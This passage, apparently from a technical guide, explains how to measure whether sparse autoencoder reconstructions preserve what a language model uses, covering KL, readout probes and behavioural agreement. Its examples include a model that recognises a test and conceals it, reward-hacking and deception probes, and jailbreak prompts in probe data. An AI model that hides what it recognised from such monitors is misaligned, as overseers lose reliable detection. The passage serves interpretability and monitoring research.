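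Compute-equivalent loss is easier to interpret, but it requires a curve relating loss to compute for models of the same kind, which developers have but outsiders often lack. The measure also doesn't show which abilities have suffered. A large model with a damaged layer may fail on different prompts from a smaller model with the same average loss. Researchers who can't compute it should at least report the three raw losses, so that readers can see what the percentage leaves out.

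### KL as a weighted squared error

For small errors, downstream KL is approximately a squared error with weights that come from the model. Let δ = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error. The model's final layer computes a score, or logit, for every token, and softmax turns these logits z into probabilities p. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the approximation in three steps.

First, a small error changes the logits almost linearly:

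Δz ≈ Jδ

J is the Jacobian matrix, whose entries state how fast each logit changes with each number in the activation.

Second, KL is zero when the logits don't change and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there and no linear term. The leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ F Δz, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Let F be the Fisher information matrix for the token probabilities and Δz the vector of logit changes. Then ΔzᵀFΔz is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, this variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities stay the same.

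Third, substituting Jδ for Δz gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀFJ

G is the Fisher matrix pulled back from the outputs to the activation. If G were a multiple of the identity matrix, KL would be proportional to ordinary squared error.

For example, suppose a model has two possible outputs, "refuse" and "comply", and an activation with two components. The first component adds directly to the logit for refusing, and the second doesn't affect the output. When the probability p of refusing is 0.5, G has the entry p(1 − p) = 0.25 for the first component and zeros elsewhere.

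| Error δ | Length | Change in logit | ½ δᵀGδ | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Squared error gives both errors the same score. In the earlier three-component example, the analyst set the weight of 16 by hand. G supplies weights automatically, but they reflect only the effect on the next token, not safety.

The weights also change with the model's confidence. If the model refuses with probability 99%, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and the same error adds roughly a twenty-fifth as much KL as it would at even odds. An error that lowers the logit by 1 reduces the probability of refusing to 97.3%. This nearly triples the chance of complying, from 1% to 2.7%, yet the KL is only 0.007. At even odds, a tiny KL can be enough to flip the model's preferred answer, so the circuit with the lower KL can make the wrong decision more often.

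G is very far from a multiple of the identity in practice. *FishBack* (2026) computed G in GPT-2 Small and measured how many directions carry most of its weight, using the ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are G's eigenvalues. If m directions had equal influence and the rest had none, this ratio would be m. The median for each layer ranged from about 6 to 34, out of 768 dimensions. A formula in the same paper implies that even the best multiple of the identity differs from G by at least about 98% of G's size. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that two activations that are close in ordinary distance can therefore have very different effects on the output, and distant ones can have similar effects, so training an SAE to minimise squared error need not preserve the model's predictions.

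### How well the approximation works

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the formula on an SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. In each of 303 interventions, Picozzi set one active feature to zero and measured the exact KL. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL, compared with 0.896 for how strongly the feature had been active. In a separate test on 11 models, with very small changes to the activations, the measured KL was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value.

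Removing a single feature is a much smaller change than splicing in a whole reconstruction, whose error combines everything the SAE got wrong. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) measures the effect of larger errors using random noise at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The last column below applies the quadratic formula, scaling the KL at noise level 0.5 by the square of the noise level.

| Noise level | Measured median KL | Quadratic prediction |
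|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.78 | 9.9 |

The formula is accurate while KL is below about 0.1. Beyond that, it first underestimates KL, then greatly overestimates it as the output approaches a uniform distribution. Ognev and colleagues measured KL values of around 0.5 to 0.7 for SharedSAE's competitors, which are outside the accurate range. The formula therefore helps explain why some errors matter more than others, but an analyst who wants the downstream KL of a reconstruction should splice the reconstruction into the model and measure the KL.

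A large effect on the output also doesn't prove that the model itself relies on a feature. Removing a feature from an SAE reconstruction can do damage because other features had been cancelling part of it. Delisle and Tan found this in models with massive activations, where several features jointly rebuild the dominant direction and their components in other directions cancel out. In four models, removing only an important feature's components outside the dominant direction did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The damage came mostly from disrupting this cancellation within the SAE, which is probably why so few of the "most important" features reappeared in a second training run.

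### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2 Small's activations with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The SAE reconstructions raised KL by roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. If SAE errors were harmless leftovers, the two increases should have been about equal. The gap remained when he spliced at a single token, so a build-up of errors across the text couldn't explain it. It also remained after he corrected for shrinkage.

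The result seemed to show that SAEs systematically lose what the model needs most. But the comparison depends on what counts as a fair random error. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, and most directions in GPT-2 Small hardly affect the output. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives the expected KL of such an error, for small lengths ε in d dimensions:

expected KL ≈ ε² tr(G) / (2d)

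The trace tr(G) is the sum of the eigenvalues, so a random error is weighted, on average, by the mean eigenvalue. If 20 of 768 directions had equal influence and the others had none, a random error would have on average 2.6% of its squared length in the influential directions. An SAE error of the same length with 5–12% there would produce 2 to 4.5 times the KL. SAE errors could have this larger share simply because they lie in directions along which real activations vary, and those directions are more likely to affect the output.

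Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation on about 2 million tokens. In one baseline, they took the difference between two other real activations, scaled it to the length of the SAE error, and added it to the original activation. In the other, they used the difference between two artificial activations generated with the same average and covariance as real ones. An earlier comparison had moved each activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original activation and so disturbs the output especially strongly. Both baselines avoid this flaw.

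Compared with the new baselines, the KL of SAE reconstructions no longer looked unusually high. At layer 6, it nearly matched the KL for the artificial differences, across SAEs with different numbers of active features. The match was worse at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. They compared mostly averages, in one small model.

The newer comparison weakens the claim that SAE errors are pathological, but it is little evidence in SAEs' favor. An SAE whose errors do as much damage as a random mixture of real activations isn't specially preserving the directions the model uses. A KL above the isotropic baseline also doesn't necessarily count against an SAE. If an SAE has found the model's real features but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors will lie along those features and affect the output more than errors in arbitrary directions. To tell these cases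 apart, an analyst would have to look at *which* errors cause the damage. Zaher and colleagues still cited the several-fold inflation in 2026, so readers who see that figure should check which baseline it uses.

### When activation error is enough

Squared error and downstream KL often agree within one family of SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that KL followed a clean power law in the squared error when they kept the number of active features fixed and varied only the size of the SAE. But TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than other designs at the same squared error, and the relation no longer held when the researchers changed the number of active features after training. Activation error can therefore stand in for KL when choosing a dictionary size, but not when comparing designs. For example, the two measures ranked SharedSAE's competitors differently on two of four models.

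Correcting the activation error for massive activations makes it agree more closely with the change in the model's output distribution. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, content error fell, and splicing in the reconstructions degraded the model by up to 44% less with the same number of active features.

A low KL is no better than a low squared error as evidence that an SAE's features are real. Korznikov and colleagues spliced SAEs with partly frozen random parameters into the model and found that loss and KL were only modestly higher than with fully trained SAEs. The version whose dictionary vectors had to stay close to their random starting points did about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better.

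### Training SAEs on KL

If downstream KL is the better measure of what the model uses, an obvious step is to train on it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for GPT-2 Small. They kept the language model's weights fixed and trained three kinds of SAE, each with a penalty on feature activity:

- A local SAE minimises squared error at its own layer.
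- An end-to-end SAE minimises the KL between the original and spliced outputs, with no requirement to match the activation.
- An end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction minimises KL plus the squared error in the activations at all *later* layers.

With the same number of active features, both kinds of end-to-end SAE increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. The table shows three SAEs from layer 6 with similar loss increases.

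| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE for the same effect on the output, so much of what it encoded evidently made little difference to the next token. In a related approach, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues use gradients during training in *Features that Make a Difference* so that the SAE doesn't miss features that have small values but strongly influence the output.

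Braun and colleagues warn that an end-to-end SAE can produce an activation that never occurs in the original model but still leads the later layers to the right answer. The outputs then match even though the computation between the SAE and the output is different. Two of their results suggest that this happens. Activations in later layers were much further from the originals with the end-to-end SAE than with the local one. Two end-to-end SAEs with different random starting points also learned quite different features, which could mean there are many ways to reach the same outputs.

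Adding the downstream reconstruction terms largely solved both problems. Errors in the later layers became almost the same as for the local SAE, and the features became similar from one training run to the next. The extra terms are plain squared errors, so they have the same weaknesses as activation error at those layers. But this version is better than one trained on KL alone for supporting a claim that a feature *causes* a refusal, because that claim is about how the model produces the refusal as well as the output itself.

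Lee and Heimersheim found another sign that training on KL exploits particular properties of the later layers. They extended the error vectors of Braun and colleagues' SAEs beyond their original length. For local SAEs, KL rose much as it did for the covariance-matched differences. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply, while two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The errors of end-to-end SAEs thus lie in directions that affect the output little, but only up to that length. The features of these SAEs also had no stronger effect on the output than those of local SAEs, contrary to what Lee and Heimersheim had expected.

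End-to-end training also takes a lot of compute, because every step runs the language model both with and without the SAE. Braun and colleagues report training times 2 to 3.5 times as long. To reduce this, Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and used a mixture of KL and squared error only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This reduced the increase in loss by 20–50% and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, except for SAEs with only 20 active features.

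Using KL alone in the final phase gave the same loss as the mixture but a much worse squared error. A very small, rank-2 adjustment to the SAE achieved more than half of the improvement. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple, easily corrected fault. If he is right, some of the difference in KL between two published SAEs may reflect whether anyone corrected this fault rather than how much the SAEs capture about the model.

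The short KL phase improved the SAEs' KL, but it raised some scores and lowered others on SAEBench, which tests SAEs on practical interpretability tasks. SAEs trained end to end from the start had a similar loss but clearly lower scores on several tests. One of these tests checks whether researchers can use the features to change one fact in the model's output, such as where a city is, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may suffer because it can't shuffle tokens from different texts, but allows that the benchmark could favour tidy features over faithful ones. In any case, two SAEs with nearly equal effects on the output can differ in how well they support conclusions about causes.

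### What the mean hides

Suppose that one reconstruction has a KL of 3 on one prompt in 1,000 and 0.01 on the others. Its mean is

0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.013

A second reconstruction has a KL of 0.02 on every prompt. The first has a much lower mean KL. But if the original model would almost certainly refuse the rare prompt, a KL of 3 at the deciding token means that the spliced model refuses with a probability of about 5%. An analyst who studied the first reconstruction could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't refuse the one prompt that matters.

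The second reconstruction can't fail this badly at any single token. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 for a KL of 0.02. A refusal probability of 99% would stay at 89% or above. The first reconstruction's mean KL gives no such guarantee for a particular prompt.

The first reconstruction still looks better at the 99th percentile, where its KL is 0.01 and the second's is 0.02. Only the maximum, or a percentile above the 99.9th, would show the failure, and only if the sample included such a prompt. The analyst should therefore collect the relevant prompts deliberately and report their KL separately.

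Averaging over tokens hides failures in the same way. The first few words of a model's answer often determine whether it refuses. If the KL is 3 at one of these tokens in a 500-token text and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.006. Measuring KL at the tokens that determine the outcome avoids this problem.

Small values can also add up over a long answer. The KL between the distributions of complete answers equals the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over answers that the original model would write. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token answer has a total KL of 2, and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much the two distributions can differ. The two models might still behave alike, but the analyst would have to compare answers from both to find out.

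### Knowledge that the model isn't using

A perfect downstream KL is compatible with losing exactly the information that an analyst wants. One case is the model described earlier, which has recognised a test without this affecting the words that follow. If u is the direction in the activation that carries the recognition, moving along u changes none of the logits. Then Ju = 0, and so

uᵀGu = 0

The reconstruction can omit this direction entirely without increasing the KL. Training an SAE on KL alone therefore does nothing to preserve the direction, and adding a penalty on active features favors dropping it. The information bottleneck would have the same limitation if the analyst chose the next token as its relevance variable.

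Using more varied texts helps if the model acts on the information in some of them. Analysts can also create such a text by appending a question to the original prompt, such as "Is this a test?" In a language model that reads from left to right, the added words don't change the activations at earlier positions, so an analyst can splice in the reconstructions of the original prompt's activations and measure KL on the answer. If the original model answers "yes" and the spliced model doesn't, the reconstruction has lost information that the model had stored but not yet used.

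This works only if the recognition affects the answer. A model that conceals what it has recognised may answer "no" with or without the information, so the KL would be close to zero either way.

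## Measuring whether information can still be read out

A model that conceals what it has recognised may still carry that information in its activations. An analyst can look for it with a probe, a simple predictor trained on labelled activations. To check whether a reconstruction has kept the information, the analyst trains one probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions, then compares their accuracy. This test does not use the model's later layers, so it can detect a loss of information even when downstream KL is zero.

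### Refitted and fixed readouts

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The analyst creates a refitted readout by learning new weights from the reconstructions, whereas the model's later layers are a fixed readout.

A probe refitted to the reconstructions can lose no accuracy even when the reconstructions would disrupt the model's later layers. Suppose a reconstruction swaps the first two components of every activation. The refitted probe learns the swap and works as well as before, but a later layer that uses the first component to trigger refusals now receives the second component instead.

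A probe trained on the original activations and reused without refitting is also a fixed readout. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied a published probe for reward hacking to the model Qwen3-8B. The reward hacking here was code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. The probe's margin, which indicates how strongly it responds, was 3.84 on the original activations and 1.00 on SAE reconstructions. Because the probe is linear, the other 74% of the margin was in the reconstruction error.

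This loss would also have misled an analyst about what the probe relies on. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on reconstructions but only 2.1% on the original activations. A new probe might have recovered more of the signal from the reconstructions, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report one. Their result matters most for running an existing detector on reconstructions. A refitted readout is a better test of whether a model represents something, because that conclusion doesn't depend on where in the activation the information sits.

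### A distortion measure for readouts

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, turns the comparison of refitted readouts into a distortion measure. ("Decoder" in the title means a readout, not the second half of an SAE.) The readout is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let X be a table with one activation in each of its n rows, and let y list the value of the target for each row, such as 1 for a test and 0 for an ordinary prompt. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

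(1/n) ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting predictions are K_X y, with

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

This matrix is the ridge prediction operator. It depends on the activations but not on the target, so one matrix gives the best ridge predictions for every possible y. Reconstructions X̂ have their own operator K_X̂, and the distortion for a target y is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

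d(y) = ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

Deshpande uses two prompts with two-dimensional activations to prove that squared error and sparsity don't determine this distortion. The table follows the paper's numerical example, with λ = 0.5. Each row of X is the activation for one prompt. The dictionary has two entries, one for each component, so every reconstruction below has exactly one active feature per prompt.

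| | Original | First reconstruction | Second reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation for prompt A | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Activation for prompt B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Total squared error | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prediction for A, if only A is a test | 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.5 |
| Prediction for B, if only B is a test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.692 |
| Distortion, if only A is a test | | 0.037 | 0 |
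| Distortion, if only B is a test | | 0 | 0.037 |

The predictions follow from the formula for K_X. When the activations lie along separate axes, the prediction for a prompt whose target is 1 is t²/(t² + nλ), where t is the length of its activation. Here nλ is 1, so a length of 1 gives 0.5 and a length of 1.5 gives 0.692. The prediction rises with t, so changing the length of a prompt's activation always changes its readout. The first reconstruction leaves the readout for B unchanged and alters the one for A, and the second does the reverse. The proof works for any positive λ.

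Distortion can rise even when a readout becomes more accurate. The right answer for A is 1, and 0.692 is closer to it than 0.5. If the first reconstruction were (0.5, 0) instead of (1.5, 0), the squared error would be the same, but the prediction would fall to 0.2 and the distortion would be 0.09. The measure also counts uniform shrinkage as distortion, because the same penalty restricts a readout more when the activations are smaller. An analyst should therefore also check the accuracy of the two readouts.

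### From a set of targets to one number

To get a single score, someone has to declare which targets matter and how much. If y is drawn at random from the declared set, the expected distortion is

D² = E‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖² = tr(Σ_y (K_X − K_X̂)ᵀ(K_X − K_X̂))

where Σ_y = E[yyᵀ] records the weight on each target and combination of targets. Equal weights on the two targets in the table give both reconstructions the same score, 0.037. If the target for A gets three times the weight of the target for B, the scores become 0.111 and 0.037, and the second reconstruction wins.

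Even with equal weights, the readout measure changes how much each component matters to a reconstruction's score. In the earlier three-component example, with variances of 16, 4 and 0.25, losing the first component adds 64 times as much squared error as losing the third, which carried the test signal. Under the readout measure, leaving out a component of variance s adds (s/(s + λ))² to the distortion. With λ = 0.1, the amounts for the three components are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.51, because extra variance adds almost nothing once a component is easy to read.

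The order stays the same, though. A reconstruction that keeps only two components would still drop the third, unless the analyst gave targets along it about 1.9 times the weight of targets along the second. Under squared error, the weight would have to be 16 times as large. Deshpande derives this rule for reconstructions that keep a fixed number of directions. SAEs use different features for each token, so the rule is only a rough guide to what they will do.

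Deshpande also trained SAEs on artificial data with a declared family of targets that depended on weaker features. Adding readout distortion to the training loss lowered the median readout distortion on new targets in that family from 0.176 to 0.133, with no observed increase in squared error. The training loss still includes squared error because readout distortion alone would allow any rotation of the activations, including the component swap described earlier. The model's later layers can't undo a rotation the way refitted readouts can.

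### Results on GPT-2 Small

Nobody has a list of all the targets that matter in a real language model, so Deshpande gave equal weight to every direction in the space of possible targets for GPT-2 Small. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on activations after block 8, each SAE with 16,384 features and about 32 active at a time. In each pair, the first SAE was trained to minimise squared error alone, and the second to minimise squared error plus readout distortion. The table shows how the second SAE differed from the first.

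| Pair | Readout distortion | Downstream KL | Accuracy on the name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% lower | 1.0% lower | 2.4 points lower |
| 2 | 11.4% lower | 2.6% lower | 0.9 points lower |
| 3 | 10.8% lower | 2.2% lower | 1.5 points lower |

Squared error was nearly identical within each pair, but slightly lower for the new SAEs. The name task comes from the earlier circuit example, in which the model must work out that John gave the necklace to Mary. The original model gets 99.7% of these prompts right, so nearly every error after splicing is a change in its behaviour. The new SAEs preserved more readouts and slightly more of the average output distribution, but they damaged this behaviour more. An analyst can't substitute one of these measures for another, even when squared error and sparsity match.

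The average also hides differences between targets. Deshpande tried 4,096 random targets on each group of tokens. The new SAEs were clearly better on 67–69% of the targets and clearly worse on 9–10%, with no clear difference on the rest. Someone who cares about a single target could therefore find that the new SAEs are worse for it.

The evidence covers only three pairs of SAEs at one layer of a small model, and the targets were random lists of numbers with no meaning attached. The evaluation also split the text into groups of 128 tokens, then fitted each readout and measured its predictions on the same tokens, whereas a detector has to work on activations it hasn't seen before.

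A separate test used 113 labelled tasks and one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M. Probes on the full reconstructions did about equally well for both SAEs. Probes limited to five features did slightly worse with the new SAE, by 0.004 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So far, the 11% improvement hasn't made any concept people care about easier to detect.

### Probes for harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the test most relevant to safety. They trained probes on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. They used about 4,000 training prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's refusals. A prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

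They then tested the probes on shifted data, which differed systematically from the training prompts. This set drew on other collections of requests and used two jailbreaks absent from training. It also included harmless requests built around harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Probes on the original activations scored 1.0 on ordinary held-out prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. The next table shows how much lower probes trained on SAE reconstructions scored.

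| SAE | Gap on ordinary held-out prompts | Gap on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

An analyst who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the reconstructions kept practically everything. On shifted prompts, the probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly when given the Gemma Scope reconstructions, compared with about one in 1,000 when given the original activations. One plausible explanation is that the SAE lost part of the signal for harmful intent, and the probe compensated with cues that worked only for the jailbreaks in the training set. The result comes from one concept at one layer, and Smith and colleagues say their setup may be noisy. But if a refitted probe can use such cues, its score will not show the loss until it is tested on prompts where the cues no longer work.

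### Probes on a few features

Most comparisons of SAE probes with ordinary probes use the SAE's feature scores rather than the reconstruction. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of dictionary vectors, so any linear probe on it is also a linear probe on the full list of feature scores. A probe restricted to a few features instead tests whether the SAE has concentrated the concept in those features, so it can fail even if the reconstruction has lost nothing.

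Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest comparison, on 113 yes-or-no datasets with Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on up to 128 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and compared them with five standard methods applied to the original activations. For each dataset, they picked the method that scored best on validation data. They picked the SAE probe on 14 datasets, and including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no average advantage when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

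Weaker baselines would have made SAEs look better. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes that used features from every token in the prompt with ordinary probes that used only the last token, the SAE probes did better 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

The SAE probes also tended to do worse on eight datasets with shifted test data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Other features may still have carried the phrase, so the reconstruction didn't necessarily lose it. But an analyst who reads the feature's label as "mentions of living rooms" will overestimate what the feature detects.

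The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to drawing conclusions about SAEs from such experiments. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe on a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a large gap still counts against SAEs, since it means either that harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts or that the SAE failed to find it. Marks's objection is a good one for probes on a few features, but it doesn't explain the gap on full reconstructions, because a perfect reconstruction would leave no gap.

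Some experiments favour the features. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on disguised harmful requests that had got past the model's refusals. A probe on features related to refusal separated these from the plain harmful requests, while a probe on the original activations did not. But the paper counted "harmless" as the correct answer for a successful jailbreak, whereas DeepMind labelled such requests harmful. The probe on the original activations was arguably right about the user's intent and wrong only about whether the model would refuse. Which probe looks better depends on whether the analyst wants to detect harmful intent or predict refusal.

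Equal scores can also be uninformative. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained deception probes on Gemma 2 27B and tested them on four kinds of lie that differed from the training examples. Logistic probes scored 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 on the original activations, and 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 on SAE features. Chance is 0.5, so three of the four comparisons are between probes that don't work. The probes they trained and tested on the same kind of lie give a more useful comparison. These scored 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 on the original activations, and 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 on SAE features, so the features kept nearly all of what the probes could find.

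Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well features work as detectors. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared SAE designs on artificial activations with known features. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations from smaller subsets of their dictionaries, detected the true features best, although they explained relatively little variance. Good detection isn't strong evidence that an SAE has learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues found that probes on five features did only 3–8% worse when the SAE had frozen random parts than when it was fully trained.

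### What "the model knows X" adds

Saying that a model *knows* something usually suggests that it uses the information, which a successful probe can't show. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with a probe that separated true from false statements at an AUROC of 0.98, in a version of Gemma 2 9B they had instructed to answer deceptively.

Removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's true-or-false answer on 6% of statements, compared with about 1% for 16 random features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both alignment with the probe and influence on the output changed the answer on 12%. The model therefore used some of the information the probe read, but the features most aligned with the probe weren't the ones that most influenced the model's answer.

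### Running the comparison

The labels should match the safety conclusion exactly. For example, a successful jailbreak should be labeled true for "the user wants something harmful" but false for "the model will refuse." The analyst should also look for cues that happen to correlate with the labels. Smith and colleagues noticed, through an SAE feature that responded to question marks, that only their harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

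The analyst then fits the same type of probe to the original activations and to the reconstructions, using the same prompts and token positions. Each probe needs its own regularization penalty, chosen on validation data, or shrinkage in the reconstructions could look like lost information. The probe on the reconstructions can occasionally be more accurate than the one on the original activations. The SAE's encoder sets most feature scores to zero, which may make a property easier to read out with a linear probe even though the encoder adds no information.

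The analyst should test both probes on new prompts of the same kind, then on shifted prompts with different topics, formats, languages or jailbreaks. The analyst should report both the difference in scores and how often the probes disagree on the same prompt, because equally accurate probes can still lead to different conclusions. Two probes trained on different samples of the original activations will also disagree sometimes, and their rate of disagreement is the baseline.

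Small differences in probe accuracy may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used different random seeds to repeat a standard evaluation based on the 113 datasets. For probes on five features, a difference in accuracy between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.008. This metric was among the least noisy tested, and results on a single dataset would probably need a wider margin.

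Control targets make the result easier to interpret:

- With shuffled labels, both probes should fall to chance on new prompts. If they don't, information about the test set has leaked into training.
- A target that the reconstruction should easily preserve, such as the topic of the prompt, shows whether the procedure works at all.
- A target that the SAE has no feature for shows how well a probe can do by combining other features. Chanin built such targets from artificial data with 16,384 known features and SAEs with only 4,096 dictionary entries.

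If the probe performs near chance on the original activations, the comparison can't show whether the reconstruction lost anything. The information may be absent, or present in a form a linear probe can't read. The analyst can try a more flexible probe, but a sufficiently flexible one might compute from the text that a prompt is a test, even if the model never did.

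## Measuring agreement in behaviour

A probe can show that a reconstruction still contains some information, but not that the model would act on it in the same way. For a conclusion about what the model does, such as "it will refuse such requests", an analyst can compare actions directly. The analyst runs the original model M and the spliced model or isolated circuit M̂ on the same N prompts, and counts how often they do the same thing:

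agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[a(M, s) = a(M̂, s)]

Here a(M, s) is what model M does on prompt s, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If a is the verdict that the safety conclusion depends on, the share of disagreements is the ideal distortion measure described earlier.

### Tokens, answers and actions

The most fine-grained comparison checks whether two models give the same most likely next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used it to test a replacement model, in which sparse features replace the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token position separately. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement gave the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers kept only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

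Token agreement counts a change from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately" as a disagreement, although both words begin a refusal. Comparing answers to a task avoids this problem. For example, if the task is to complete a sentence with a name such as "Mary", a circuit either gives the same answer as the model or doesn't. However, few safety questions have such definite answers.

To measure refusal, someone has to judge the whole response. The judge is usually another language model, which adds errors of its own. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with quantised copies, which store each weight in 4 or 8 bits. A judge model labelled the replies, and Kaya relabelled a sample by hand. Their labels agreed on 78–90% of replies, depending on the model. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harmful content in an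 estimated 21% of replies and Kaya in 38%. Much of the gap came from replies that were cut off at the 128-token limit just as the model began to comply. The length limit and the labelling rules therefore help define the action being measured, and an analyst should fix them before making any comparison.

High overall agreement can also hide the loss of a rare action. If the original model refuses 5% of prompts and the spliced model never refuses, they still agree on 95%. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) instead reports a conditional flip rate, which is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. In this example, the flip rate would be 100%.

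### How small differences grow

Analysts usually measure token agreement by giving both models the original model's text, a procedure called teacher forcing. A disagreement at one token then does not affect the next. When the models generate text freely, each continues from its own output, so their inputs differ after the first token on which they disagree.

Under greedy decoding, each model always chooses its most likely token, so the two models' replies are identical only if they agree at every position. If they agree on each token with probability 99%, and disagreements are independent, a 100-token reply is identical with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 98% agreement, the probability falls to about 13%.

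Many of the changed words don't affect the outcome, but some determine what comes next. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that quantisation disturbed predictions most at tokens that express hesitation or open a new line of reasoning, while mathematical tokens stayed stable. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that quantisation switched 12–30% of answers to multi-step maths problems between right and wrong, but only 2–4% of answers to trivia questions, which are also easier.

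How closely Kaya's 8-bit copies agreed with the original models depended on the level at which agreement was measured. On harmless prompts, the copies changed the likelihood of the originals' replies by at most 0.002 nats per token. On harmful requests, with the first few words of a compliant reply already supplied, only 7–35% of replies matched the original's exactly, and the judge's label changed on 3–10% of prompts. The labels changed in both directions, so the share of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any model. Conclusions drawn from the copies about how often a model complies would therefore have held, but those about particular prompts would have been wrong up to a tenth of the time.

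### Comparing the original with itself

Chat models normally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs of the same model can disagree. If the original model refuses a prompt with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. If the spliced model refuses with probability q, a run of the original and a run of the spliced model disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When q is also 0.9, this is again 18%, even though the reconstruction has not changed the probability of refusal.

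The obvious correction is to subtract the original model's disagreement with itself, but this can mislead. If the spliced model always refuses, it disagrees with the original only 10% of the time, which is less than the original disagrees with itself. The analyst should instead subtract the average of both models' self-disagreement:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The result is zero only if the two refusal probabilities are equal. Estimating it takes at least two runs of each model on every prompt.

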